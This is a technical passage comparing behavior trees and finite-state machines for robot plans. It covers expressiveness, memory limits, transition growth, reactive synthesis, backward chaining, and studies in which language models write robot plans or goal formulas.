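1. Each eternal-memory decorator can change only once. After enough repetitions none of them changes any more, and they can't help the tree tell one step from another.
2. At step 4 the tree has to select "move", which returns failure. The failure reaches the root and clears all the memory nodes.
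3. At step 5 the tree therefore starts afresh. "Refill" must be its leftmost action, because the tree selected it in step 1 when all three actions were running. "Refill" would return running now, so the tree selects it again.
4. The machine drives in a screw at step 5, so the tree doesn't match it.

The proof doesn't cover every node a library might offer, and Biggar and colleagues leave open whether other additions could make trees as expressive as state machines. They also say it is unclear which real tasks need exactly this middle level.

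### Expressiveness against readability

Since a tree with a stored variable can do anything a finite-state machine can, a designer could write every plan as a tree. Biggar and colleagues argue that this can defeat the purpose of using a tree. In a tree that imitates a state machine, the order of the branches no longer matters, because the variable determines which one runs. A reader also can't understand a branch on its own, since other branches set the variable. The state machine's diagram shows the possible sequences of actions as arrows, but in the tree a reader has to work them out from the values that the leaves write.

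Programmers had a similar argument about the "go to" statement, which makes a program jump to another line. In 1968 Edsger Dijkstra opposed it, arguing that people are bad at picturing how a process unfolds over time, so a program's text should follow its execution closely. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had already proved that a program can do without such jumps if it has loops, "if" statements and some extra variables. In the simplest proof, a variable holds the number of the current block of code, and one big loop surrounds all the blocks. The tree that imitates a state machine works the same way, with ticking as the loop. Donald Knuth objected that removing the jumps this way also destroys the program's structure. Knuth and Robert Floyd also proved that some programs need the extra variables to avoid jumps, and Biggar and colleagues see their own result as the equivalent for trees.

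Some uses of memory are harder to read than others. "Door open" describes the present, and an approver can picture when it holds. "Have opened the door" depends on what the robot did earlier, which the tree doesn't show. "Region unexplored" also depends on the past, but is easier to follow if the approver can see the robot's map. The charging bit does little harm to readability, because only one leaf writes it and the rule fits in a sentence. The trade-off is plausible, but Biggar and colleagues argue for it from the structure of the formats and did not test how well people read them.

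### What no finite plan can do

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any plan with finite memory. Suppose a robot counts the guests who pass through a door and later sets out one cup for each. If its plan has 100 states, the 101 possible counts from 0 to 100 can't all lead to different states. At least two counts, say 40 and 73, must lead to the same state. If the robot then receives the same inputs in both cases, it sets out the same number of cups for 40 guests as for 73. Adding states lets the plan handle more guests, but there is still a number above which it fails.

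The robot can again use its surroundings instead of counting. If the guests are sitting at a table, it can check whether anyone is missing a cup.

Nested subtasks cause the same problem. Suppose any new request interrupts the current task, and the robot has to resume the interrupted tasks in reverse order. It needs a list of them, and the list can grow without limit. With 20 possible tasks and at most three waiting, there are 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 possible lists. Allowing a fourth brings the total to 168,421. A behavior tree can nest subtrees, but its author fixes the depth in advance.

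A robot that has to remember where it saw every object it comes across needs unlimited memory. Even for a fixed set of five objects, each in one of 20 rooms or not yet found, there are 21⁵ (about four million) combinations.

With unlimited integers a tree could do all of this, since it could simulate a Turing machine, but then no general method could check it. (A request for which the robot has no skill is a separate problem that memory doesn't solve.)

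A fixed cap is often good enough. If a robot's tray holds four parcels, a counter from 0 to 4 covers every possible count. Where no physical limit exists, the plan must include a check for reaching the cap and an acceptable response, such as refusing a fourth interruption when the cap is three. If a guest counter stops at 99 without such a check, the hundredth guest gets no cup, and the robot doesn't report why.

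The plan's author can also keep the unlimited data outside the plan. A queue or database stores the objects, and the tree only tests whether any are left. The tree stays small, and a verification tool can assume that the test may succeed or fail at any time. The tool can then still confirm that the robot never sets off with a low battery, but not that the number of cups matches the number of guests.

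### When a language model writes the leaves too

Putting data or decisions into the leaves makes a plan more flexible, but an approver who reads only the tree sees less of the plan. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) measured how much logic ends up in the leaves when a language model writes everything. They used Playful, a scripting language whose scripts run as behavior trees. The script specifies which action runs under which condition and with what priority, and Python code implements the actions, conditions and priorities.

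The model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote both parts for the humanoid robot Pepper from short requests. One behavior was to greet visitors, the other to patrol a place and politely keep people away. The researchers compared programs written with and without a set of design guidelines. According to the guidelines, a reader should not need the Python code to understand the behavior, and safety constraints must be visible in the script. The model produced working behaviors either way, but distributed the logic differently:

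| Pieces of logic, both behaviors together | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| In the script | 76 | 40 |
| In Python | 19 | 41 |
| of these, conditions | 11 | 24 |
| of these, reads and writes of memory | 8 | 17 |

Guidelines reduced the share of the logic that a reader of the script would miss from half to a fifth, but that fifth still included 11 conditions that affect what the robot does. The guidelines also led the model to reuse more code, so the patrol behavior needed 144 new lines of Python for a reviewer to read instead of 263. These counts come from two simple behaviors on one robot, and Berenz and colleagues did not formally verify either version.

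An approver who hasn't read the leaves' Python code can assume that each leaf may return any value at any time. Some guarantees still hold under this assumption. In the delivery robot's tree, the tick never reaches "deliver" while "recharge" is running, whatever the code inside "deliver" does. But if that code can switch off the charging bit, the robot may leave the charger at 50 percent, so the approver also needs an enforced list of the variables that each leaf may write.

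A model can also put almost the whole task into one leaf. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, Juhasz and Pfister (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write behavior-tree nodes for a four-legged robot, each based on the mechanism in one research paper. In the first version, some of the nodes were complete navigation programs. The researchers then built every node on a shared navigator. Five of the ten nodes never became active, and the other five were active on 88 to 100 percent of ticks and effectively replaced the navigator.

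None of the ten nodes did better than the shared navigator alone, which reached the goal in 10 of 20 simulated mazes. The tree format is probably not the reason, because when the model edited an ordinary navigation program, none of its nine versions beat the original either.

### Tests against unrestricted code

The most direct comparison of trees with free code comes from Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*. Three models that process both text and images wrote programs for simulated robot tasks. They either wrote Python freely or filled in one of five templates, including a behavior tree and a list of condition–action rules. In this part of the study, each program ran without revision and without further help from the model. The table gives the success rate of free Python in percent, followed by the change in percentage points with the behavior-tree template:

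| Tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard | 48.1 (+26.2) | 81.9 (−20.0) | 98.1 (−1.2) |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 30.6 (+4.4) | 58.8 (−24.4) | 33.8 (+6.2) |
| LIBERO-PRO, task changed | 6.9 (−2.5) | 29.4 (−7.5) | 63.1 (−9.4) |
| RoboMME, memory tasks | 29.3 (+7.5) | 52.5 (+13.6) | 74.6 (−0.4) |
| RoboTwin, two arms | 21.0 (+19.2) | 33.8 (−8.1) | 62.7 (+1.9) |
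| RoboCasa365, kitchens | 17.7 (+11.0) | 16.2 (+0.8) | 24.8 (+4.2) |
| ManiSkill3, handling objects | 26.9 (−9.0) | 41.0 (+9.6) | 54.6 (−2.9) |
| RoboDojo, mixed skills | 27.0 (−0.8) | 23.7 (+0.7) | 36.5 (−3.2) |

Averaged over the eight rows, the tree template raised Flash's success rate by 7.0 points and lowered Sonnet's by 4.4 and Opus's by only 0.6. Opus, the strongest of the three models, lost the most with the tree on the changed tasks, where the other four templates lowered its success rate even more, by 17.5 to 21.9 points.

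These numbers reflect both the limits of a format and a model's skill at writing in it. Flash could have written any of its trees in Python instead, so its gains must come from the template's guidance. Sonnet's losses on the standard LIBERO tasks could likewise be due to badly written trees rather than the limits of the tree format.

Lai and colleagues also tested state machines on 14 of the memory tasks. Flash and Opus wrote either free Python or an explicit graph of states and transitions, with 2,100 test runs per model and format. Success rates differed by at most 3.6 points, and no difference was statistically significant. The models often write state machines even when they don't have to. In one program by Flash, for example, the robot switches from a "pick" phase to an "insert" phase once its gripper holds the peg.

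Free code improved when the models could revise it after failed practice runs. On the memory tasks, eight rounds of revision raised its average success rate from 52 to 81 percent. Lai and colleagues did not let the models revise the tree template in the same way, so trees might have improved as much.

*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) also reports strong results for free code with stored state. This approach succeeded in 70 percent of trials on a robot benchmark, against 31 percent for the best previous method, and led by about 40 points on memory tasks. But the methods it was compared with were mainly learned control policies. The result supports giving robots explicit memory, which a state machine also has.

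An agent that chooses its actions as it runs has more freedom than any program written in advance. Lai and colleagues compared the two on five of the benchmarks. Condition–action rules, written before the test and never revised, succeeded in 37.8 percent of runs. A model that chose each action during the run succeeded in 46.1 percent, but it was called an average of 6.7 times per run, and the robot had to wait during each call. The difference of about eight points is one estimate of how much a fixed plan lowers the success rate.

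A robot can also combine a language model with behavior trees. In *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses the next skill during the run, and each skill is a behavior tree that the model can't change. Developers can check each skill in advance, but not the order in which the model will use them. The behavior trees react much faster than the model. In nine interventions on a walking robot, the commanded speed fell to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds. In the trials with interruptions and timeouts, the model's next action followed after 3.2 to 3.9 seconds.

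Hübel and colleagues compared this design with other agents on 161 tasks simulated in text. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this design succeeded in 51.6 percent of runs and ReAct, a standard agent that reasons in text before each action, in 41.4 percent. With a 27-billion-parameter model, both succeeded in 62.9 percent. Agents that wrote Python programs succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs with the smaller model and 36.2 percent with the larger one. All of these agents used the same skills and safety checks, so the results compare ways of choosing skills and don't show whether trees are better than code inside a skill.

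Two further tasks with a simulated arm show when programs and step-by-step choices each work best. The skills were ordinary function calls instead of trees. Wiping a table took 101 calls in a regular pattern. Agents that wrote programs could use a loop and succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, while BT-Agent, which chose one call at a time, never finished within its time limit. Restacking three cubes depended on the order in which the robot found them, and BT-Agent succeeded in 15 trials while the programs succeeded in 4.

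A finite plan could handle the decisions in both the wiping and cube-stacking tasks. Wiping needs a counter with about a hundred values, and three cubes can be stacked in only six orders, so a tree could have a branch for each order. But the tree's author would have to know about the cubes beforehand, whereas BT-Agent's model could respond to the order it found.

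## Choosing between a tree and a state machine

A behavior tree with a finite stored variable can do everything a finite-state machine can, so the choice depends mostly on who will write, change and supervise the plan, and also on how many of its behaviors may interrupt the others.

### How transitions multiply

If any state can follow any other, a machine with n states has n(n − 1) transitions, so the delivery robot's three states have 6 and ten states would have 90. An eleventh state would add 20 more, ten leading in and ten out, and the author would have to write a condition for each. In a behavior tree, the author would attach one new branch to a parent node. Iovino and colleagues write in their survey that a large state machine becomes a single block that is very hard to debug and extend.

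Many machines need far fewer transitions. A robot that works through ten steps in a fixed order needs only nine. The number rises when an urgent behavior can interrupt any step, because a flat machine needs a separate transition from every state to that behavior.

Superstates remove much of this growth. Suppose nine of the ten states are work and the tenth is "recharge":

| Design | Transitions |
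|---|---|
| Flat: any state can follow any other | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Nine working states in one superstate, plus "recharge" | 9 × 8 + 2 = 74 |
| The same, with the nine split into three groups of three | 3 × 6 + 6 + 2 = 26 |

In the last design, each group has six transitions so that any of its states can follow any other. Six more transitions let any group follow any other, and the last two lead to the charger and back.

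This saving comes with less freedom in how states connect. A transition into a superstate normally leads to a fixed starting state, so the robot can't jump from one group into the middle of another, and after charging it starts its work from the beginning. Some tools offer a "history" marker, which returns the machine to the state it was in when it left the superstate. The marker adds memory, which increases the number of reachable states. The author also has to choose groups that will still make sense after the next change to the plan.

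Grouping also lets a designer define once what happens when a robot enters or leaves a set of states. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, explain that in UML, a widely used standard for software diagrams, a state can have one behavior for entering it and another for leaving it. A superstate "driving" could switch a warning light on when the robot enters it and off when the robot leaves, whichever transition the robot takes.

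### Adding and removing behaviors

Matteo Iovino and five colleagues measured how much work such changes take in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published as a journal article in 2025. In simulation, a robot arm on a wheeled base had to pick up a cube at one table and put it down at another. They wrote the plan as a behavior tree in PyTrees and as a state machine in SMACH, a Python library for ROS. Both versions used the same skills.

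The simplest state machine ran four actions in a fixed order, and if one failed, the robot had to start again. The fault-tolerant version added a central state that checked the situation and picked the action to resume from. Every action led to this state when it failed, and each also had a transition back to itself so that the machine could check for interruptions while the action ran. The conversion took 15 changes to the diagram, while the tree needed none because it already tested its conditions on every tick.

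The researchers then changed the plan in four ways, each time starting from the tree or the fault-tolerant machine. They counted the smallest number of nodes and links that had to be added, removed or replaced:

| Change | Behavior tree | State machine | Hierarchical machine that copies the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after picking up the cube | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Try a slower, safer route if the first fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
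| Dock at the end of the task | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The flat state machine needed fewer changes than the tree in two cases and the same number in another, so the tree has no clear advantage at this size.

The difference appeared when the robot had to search for five cubes, deliver them all and then dock. The tree had 77 nodes, and the state machine had 24 nodes and 90 transitions. Adding "recharge" took 6 changes in the tree and 26 in the machine. The 26 were the new state, 23 transitions into it from the other states, one back to the central state, and one from "recharge" to itself.

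Putting those 23 states inside a superstate would replace their 23 transitions with one, so the addition would take five elements (two states and three transitions). The researchers did not test this design, although they argue that states inside a hierarchy remain hard to add and remove. Their hierarchical machine copies the tree node by node, with an exit for success, failure and running at every level. This keeps changes local, but by their formulas a plan with four actions has 141 elements, compared with 27 in the tree. The result of 6 against 26 is therefore good evidence against large flat machines but provides little evidence about well-grouped ones.

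Removing a behavior is also easier in a tree, because the author only has to detach one branch. In the state machine, the author has to delete every transition to and from the state and edit the code of the other states that refer to it. Changing priorities is easier in a tree too. To make an emergency shutdown take precedence over recharging, the author puts the shutdown branch to the left of the recharging branch. In the state machine, the author has to make every state check for the emergency before it checks the battery.

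The advantage shrinks when branches share variables, as the researchers acknowledge. If someone deletes "update charging" from the delivery robot's tree, the charging branch remains but tests a bit that no leaf sets any more.

### How large plans are in practice

In *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022) studied plans in both formats from open-source ROS projects on GitHub. They report in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications (Summary)* that most of the sampled projects had shallow plans of moderate size, whether they used trees or state machines.

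The cube experiments suggest that for plans that stay as simple as the one-cube task, a behavior tree takes about as much work to change as a state machine.

State machines have been the usual choice in robotics for decades, but one study found that the use of behavior trees was rising rapidly. The study covered only public code, so plans inside companies could be quite different.

Developers' choice of constructs depended partly on their tools. When a format came with its own modeling environment, they more often used decorators in trees and containers for running states concurrently in state machines. Otherwise they tended to write the same logic in ordinary code. In either format, a reviewer who looks only at the diagram would miss that logic.

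### Reading the plan

A state machine usually has a smaller diagram than a behavior tree. For a plan with M actions, *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* gives a total of about 7M − 1 nodes and links for a tree and about 5M + 4 for a fault-tolerant state machine. The state machine needs another M − 1 for each state that can interrupt all the others.

| States that can interrupt all others | State machine | Compared with the tree's 7M − 1 |
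|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5M + 4 | smaller from three actions up |
| 1 | 6M + 3 | smaller from five actions up |
| 2 | 7M + 2 | always larger |

The five-cube plan with recharging has one such state, and its machine had 140 elements, while its tree had 159. Adding a second interrupting behavior, such as an emergency shutdown, would make the machine slightly larger than the tree. These formulas assume a flat machine and a tree in which nearly every action has its own condition. A compact tree can be much smaller. One for the cube task had 9 nodes and 8 links.

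The paper also reports cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how complicated a program's branching is. The five-cube plan with recharging scored 92 as a state machine and 1 as a tree. The score is the number of links minus the number of nodes, plus the number of exits, plus one. A tree always has one link fewer than it has nodes, so any tree with a single exit scores 1, regardless of its size. The score therefore doesn't measure how hard a particular tree is to read.

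In a state machine diagram, the arrows leaving the current state show everything the robot might do next. In a tree, the next tick can move the robot to a distant branch, and a supervisor has to know the rules of sequences and fallbacks to predict which one. But a reader can collapse a subtree into a single box and still follow the rest, and software can color the nodes by their latest return value to make the robot easier to follow as it works. Iovino and his coauthors expect novices to find state machines more intuitive, especially for short tasks, but they didn't run a study with readers.

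*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants used Groot, a graphical editor for behavior trees, or FlexBE, a tool for state machines. Dragule (2026) reports in a thesis abstract that both ranked above average in comprehension.

*Coordinating Task Switching in a Robotics Multi-Agent System Using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes how the developers of a team of cooperating robots replaced its state machine with a behavior tree. Adding a role now takes one extra node, which handles the swap with a compatible role. But the developers concede that the tree's drawing may look more complex than the old one, and attribute this to the tree showing more of what the system does. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the developers judged their own redesign.

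### Interruptions and computing cost

A state machine can stay idle until an event arrives, such as a "battery low" signal. A behavior tree normally tests its conditions again on every tick, even if nothing has changed. Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) chose a state machine partly for this reason in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*. Their system loads skills when it needs them and unloads them afterwards, which should save memory and energy on long missions. They argue that a whole tree has to stay in memory because a tick can reach any branch. However, they have not yet measured the savings, and a tree could also wait to load a skill until a tick reaches its leaf.

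Ticking a tree usually takes little computation. An 80-node tree ticked 100 times a second runs at most 8,000 nodes a second, which a modern processor can handle easily if each node only reads a variable. Ticking takes far more computation if a condition analyses a camera image each time, but a separate program can analyse the images at its own pace and store the result for the tree to read. On a small battery-powered sensor that sleeps most of the day, even simple ticks could matter, because they keep waking the processor.

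Trees also don't have to tick at fixed intervals. Iovino and colleagues point out that a tree can react equally well if the program ticks it only when a relevant event occurs, as long as something tracks all outside changes. Ticking only at the end of each action would make the tree less reactive.

State machines don't always wait for events. In the cube experiments, the SMACH machine polled much as a tree does, checking the battery repeatedly from inside every state, so those experiments could not show what an event-driven machine saves. In both formats, the worst-case number of conditions to check grew in proportion to the size of the plan.

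Waiting for events also risks missing them. If the "battery low" signal arrives while the machine is in a state with no transition for it, many implementations discard the signal, and the robot continues its task. A tree that reads the battery level on every tick detects a low battery on the next tick. An event-driven machine can get the same protection by checking the level whenever it enters a state, but this requires writing more conditions.

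Given the same skills and a careful design, a robot behaves much the same with either format. Iovino and his coauthors also tried both plans on a real ABB robot. With each plan, when the robot's simulated battery ran low on the way to the delivery station, it went to recharge, then delivered the object and docked.

### Combining the two

Many robots have a few modes that people need to see and control, and many smaller decisions within one of those modes. A state machine can handle the modes while each state runs a behavior tree. For the delivery robot, the top level might look like this:

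| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| manual or automatic | stopped | someone presses the emergency button |
| stopped | manual | the operator resets the robot |
| manual | automatic | the operator hands over control |
| automatic | manual | the operator takes over, or the tree returns failure |

The delivery tree runs only in "automatic" mode. An operator can read the current mode from a display, and a developer can add a delivery behavior without changing the modes. The three modes raise the robot's maximum number of combinations from 12 to 36, which is still easy to check.

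The author has to decide what happens to the tree when the machine changes mode. When the robot leaves "automatic", the machine must halt the tree, or "deliver" may keep driving while the operator steers. The author also has to decide what the tree remembers. If the machine clears the charging bit on every change of mode, a robot that was charging at 50 percent will go back to work when the operator returns it to "automatic".

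*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* recommends this arrangement for plans that people need to supervise and developers need to extend. It cites the mining robot that places explosive charges, whose operators use a state machine to switch between modes while trees control its behavior. Zutell, Conner and Schillinger (2022), in *Flexible Behavior Trees*, added the combination to FlexBE through states that start and supervise a tree. They demonstrated it on a small wheeled robot in simulation and on hardware.

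A leaf of a tree can also contain a state machine. This suits a procedure that has a strict order and needs a lot of memory, such as taking a lift, in which the robot calls the lift, waits, enters, rides and leaves. The leaf returns "running" until the robot is out. If a higher branch interrupts the leaf, the machine can respond according to its current state, for example by making the robot leave the lift before the machine reports that it has stopped. An approver has to review the machine separately, since the tree shows it only as a single leaf.

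### Criteria for deciding

A designer choosing between the two can start by listing the behaviors and marking each one that must be able to interrupt all the others. The number of behaviors marked often matters more to the choice than the total number.

| Situation | Format to try first |
|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps, at most one interrupting behavior, few changes expected | state machine |
| Two or more interrupting behaviors, or priorities that may change | behavior tree |
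| Developers will add or reuse behaviors for years | behavior tree |
| Several branches would depend on the same stored variable | state machine |
| Operators must see and switch modes | state machine on top, trees inside |
| The processor sleeps between rare events | event-driven state machine, after measuring the cost |

The team's experience can matter more than a small difference between the diagrams. Developers who know state machines well will probably make fewer mistakes in a grouped machine than in their first tree. If a language model will write the plan, how reliably it writes each format also matters.

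Some missions fit neither format well. Filippone and colleagues find that trees and state machines both offer little support for human tasks or for links to outside business processes. If a nurse has to sign for each delivery and a hospital database has to record it, the plan's author could describe the whole process in BPMN, a standard notation for business workflows. BPMN is less common in robotics and takes more modeling work, so a tree or state machine could still control the robot's part.

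For the delivery robot with three actions and one interrupting behavior, either format will work. If the operator later asks for an emergency stop and a manual mode, the simplest extension would be a small state machine with the existing tree inside it, because the tree could stay as it is.

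## Building a plan from goals and action descriptions

An algorithm can build the delivery robot's plan if the author supplies a goal and describes what must be true before each action starts and what the action changes. A proof about the algorithm then covers every plan it produces, as long as the descriptions are accurate.

### Backward chaining

Backward chaining starts from the goal and works back through the actions that could bring it about. Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016), in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, used it to build trees while a robot was running. Suppose the delivery robot's recipient sits behind a door that the robot can open only with an empty gripper:

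| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| open door | gripper empty | door open | – |
| fetch parcel | – | holding parcel | gripper empty |
| put down parcel | – | gripper empty | holding parcel |
| deliver | holding parcel, door open | parcel delivered, gripper empty | holding parcel |

At the start the robot has no parcel and the door is closed. The algorithm alternates between ticking the tree and extending it:

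1. The tree is a single condition, "parcel delivered?", which fails.
2. "Deliver" would make it true. The algorithm replaces the condition with a fallback over the same condition and a sequence of "holding parcel?", "door open?" and "deliver".
3. The next tick fails at "holding parcel?". The algorithm replaces it with a fallback over "holding parcel?" and "fetch parcel", and the robot fetches a parcel.
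4. Now the tick fails at "door open?". The algorithm puts in a fallback over "door open?" and a sequence of "gripper empty?" and "open door".
5. This creates a conflict, because the branch to the left has just filled the gripper. The algorithm moves the door branch to the left of the parcel branch.
6. The next tick fails at "gripper empty?", and the algorithm replaces it with a fallback over "gripper empty?" and "put down parcel".

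```
Fallback
├── parcel delivered?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── door open?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Fallback
    │       │   ├── gripper empty?
    │       │   └── put down parcel
    │       └── open door
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── holding parcel?
    │   └── fetch parcel
    └── deliver
```

("Deliver" empties the gripper too, but it needs an open door, so a branch for it under "gripper empty?" could never run. The tree above omits it.)

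The robot puts the parcel down, opens the door, picks the parcel up again and delivers it. If the door is closed when the next order arrives, the robot opens it before fetching anything. The robot skips that step if a colleague opens the door first, and picks the parcel up again if it slips out of the gripper, without needing a new plan in either case. An approver who wants to see the whole tree beforehand can run the same procedure in simulation.

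Colledanchise and colleagues assume that some order without conflicts exists. Other planners avoid the reordering step by working back with whole sets of conditions. One is OBTEA, the algorithm that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) present in *Integrating Intent Understanding and Optimal Behavior Planning for Behavior Tree Generation*. If a set of conditions c must hold after action a, the set that must hold before it is

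c′ = pre(a) ∪ (c \ add(a)),

where pre(a) is what the action requires and add(a) is what it makes true. "Deliver" needs {holding parcel, door open}. Going back through "fetch parcel" leaves {door open}, and going back from there through "open door" leaves {gripper empty}. The other order would require an empty gripper and a held parcel at the same time, so it leads nowhere.

OBTEA always extends the lowest-cost set first, which gives the plan with the lowest total action cost. In the worst case, its running time grows with |A| |S| log |S|, for |A| actions and |S| states. This can be large because |S| is subject to state explosion.

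### When the tree is certain to reach its goal

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for a robot running a behavior tree to reach its goal in bounded time. The tree divides all situations into N regions according to the action it selects in each. If the designer can number the regions so that every action leads only to a higher-numbered region or to the goal, and the robot never stays in one region longer than a time τ, then the robot reaches the goal within N × τ.

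The delivery tree has four such regions until the parcel arrives:

| | Situation | Action | Must stay true meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | door closed, parcel held | put down parcel | – |
| 2 | door closed, gripper empty | open door | gripper empty, until the door is open |
| 3 | door open, no parcel | fetch parcel | door open |
| 4 | door open, parcel held | deliver | door open and parcel held, until delivery |

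If no action takes more than two minutes, the parcel arrives within eight minutes. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) allows the regions to branch instead of following a single numbered order, provided the possible transitions between them contain no cycle.

The guarantee is easiest to lose in the last column. Suppose the door has a spring that closes it after 30 seconds, and fetching the parcel takes 40. The robot comes back with the parcel to a closed door, puts the parcel down, opens the door, picks the parcel up, and finds the door closed again. It can repeat this until its battery is empty, even though the tree selects the action its author intended on every tick. *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (Kartašev, Salér and Ögren, 2021) uses these requirements to train each skill to reach its own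 subgoal without undoing earlier ones.

Occasional setbacks do less harm. If each transition goes forward with probability at least p, Ögren and Sprague bound the expected number of transitions by N/pᴺ, where N is the number of regions. With four regions, the bound is about six transitions when p = 0.9 and 64 when p = 0.5.

The battery is handled the same way, as a higher-priority goal placed to the left of the delivery. "Deliver" then also has to keep the battery above its limit. Since driving drains the battery, the robot must set off with enough charge for the whole trip. When one way of reaching a subgoal fails and the robot tries another, the second may make the first look possible again, causing the robot to switch back and forth. Ögren and Sprague also note that a tree covering every situation the robot might face can become very large.

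### State machines from temporal logic

The corresponding method for state machines is reactive synthesis. A designer writes a specification in temporal logic, a notation for properties of whole runs, and a program either produces a machine that satisfies the specification or reports that none exists.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G(deliver → door open) is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, in this case driving into a closed door. GF(parcel delivered) is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, in this case repeatedly.

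The program treats the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The surroundings determine the inputs, such as whether an attempt to open the door succeeds, and the robot responds with an action. The robot must win against every sequence of inputs the specification allows. This differs from backward chaining, where the action descriptions list only what an action does when it works.

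Roughly, the program also works backward. It collects the situations from which the robot can complete a delivery in one move whatever the surroundings do, then the situations from which the robot can guarantee reaching one of those, and so on. It leaves out any situation in which the surroundings could make the robot break a safety rule. If the final set includes the starting situation, the stored moves make up a finite-state machine.

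For full LTL, the cost can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. At n = 5 that is already about four billion, while 2ⁿ is 32. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), for which the cost is only singly exponential. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees", and each side may contain only three kinds of statement. For the delivery robot they could be:

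| | Assumed of the surroundings | Guaranteed by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | the door is closed | no action is running |
| Always (G) | the door opens only when the robot tries, then stays open until the delivery | "deliver" runs only with a parcel and an open door |
| Again and again (GF) | the door is open | the robot completes a delivery |

Despite its restrictions, GR(1) can express most of the patterns that commonly occur in LTL specifications, according to *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language.

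Conner and colleagues generated state machines for FlexBE from lists of robot skills and their possible outcomes. In one simulated task, a robot had to take butter from a closed fridge and bread from a closed pantry and put both on the dining table. The program produced a machine with 46 states, and merging equivalent ones left 27. If opening a container fails, the machine logs the failure and tries again. The number of variables was a poor predictor of how much computation synthesis required, because that also depends on how the constraints interact.

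### What "unrealizable" tells the author

Without the assumption that the door is open again and again, the surroundings can win by making every attempt to open it fail, and the program reports that the specification is unrealizable. Some tools, including the one in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), also produce a counter-strategy, which is a way for the surroundings to win, in this case by jamming the door forever.

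*Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) distinguishes unsatisfiable specifications, where the robot fails whatever its surroundings do, from unrealizable ones, where its surroundings can make it fail. For example, a robot cannot patrol two rooms that have no connection between them, so that task is unsatisfiable. If the rooms are connected by a door that someone can close, the task is unrealizable.

A tool can also narrow down the cause by finding an unrealizable core, a minimal set of requirements that the robot can't meet together. For the jammed door, the core consists of the guarantees that the robot delivers only through an open door and that it keeps making deliveries. The author can weaken one of them, for example to "deliver or call for help", or add an assumption about the door. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes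 both kinds of repair. Adding an assumption is quicker and makes the specification realizable, but the actual door may still jam.

A realizable specification can also produce a machine that does nothing useful. In the table above, the door opens only when the robot tries to open it. If the robot never tries, the door stays closed and the assumption "the door is open again and again" is false. The specification requires deliveries only if that assumption holds, so a machine that keeps the robot still forever satisfies it.

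Conner and colleagues met a related problem in practice when they compared ways of specifying retries in six test cases from four domains. One assumed that retried actions have fair outcomes and added memory for outstanding completions. Some of the resulting machines satisfied their specifications but entered cycles from which they could never reach the goal. Only one formulation, which omitted this memory, produced executable machines in all six cases under both action encodings. Checking the finished plan is therefore still useful, and the researchers' software now searches each machine for cycles that cannot reach the goal and does not build machines that contain one.

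The proof assumes that the skills report their outcomes correctly. Conner and colleagues also flew a quadcopter using state machines that had passed the check. When the quadcopter lost position tracking, the state machine followed the failure branch as planned. However, the researchers regard these flights as evidence that the parts work together, not as proof that the flight itself is safe.

### Language models that supply the goal

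Few people who want a cup of coffee will write a logical formula for it. Chen and colleagues let a language model do this and nothing else. For "clean the table and give me a cup of coffee or tea", the model writes

¬Dirty(Table) ∧ (On(Coffee, Table) ∨ On(Tea, Table)),

and OBTEA builds the tree. A checker looks for grammatical errors and for objects or conditions that don't exist, and returns the formula to the model for up to five corrections.

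The researchers tested this on 100 requests to a simulated café waiter. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, repeated the test with a newer model and a better prompt, and without corrections. The table shows the percentage of goals that matched the intended one:

| Requests | GPT-3.5, up to five corrections (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4, same prompt, no corrections | GPT-4, new prompt, no corrections (Styrud and colleagues) |
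|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 82.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Hard | 65.0 | 85.5 | 97.0 |

With GPT-3.5, 96 percent of the hard goals were grammatical but only 65 percent were correct. The planner's guarantee covers only the formula it is given, so about a third of the hard requests would have produced a tree that reliably achieves the wrong goal. Part of the improvement came from rewriting one example in the prompt, in which "turn up the air conditioning" meant raising the temperature. That example had led GPT-4 to reverse every request about temperature. Styrud and colleagues seem to have improved the prompt using the same requests they tested it on, so accuracy on new requests could be lower.

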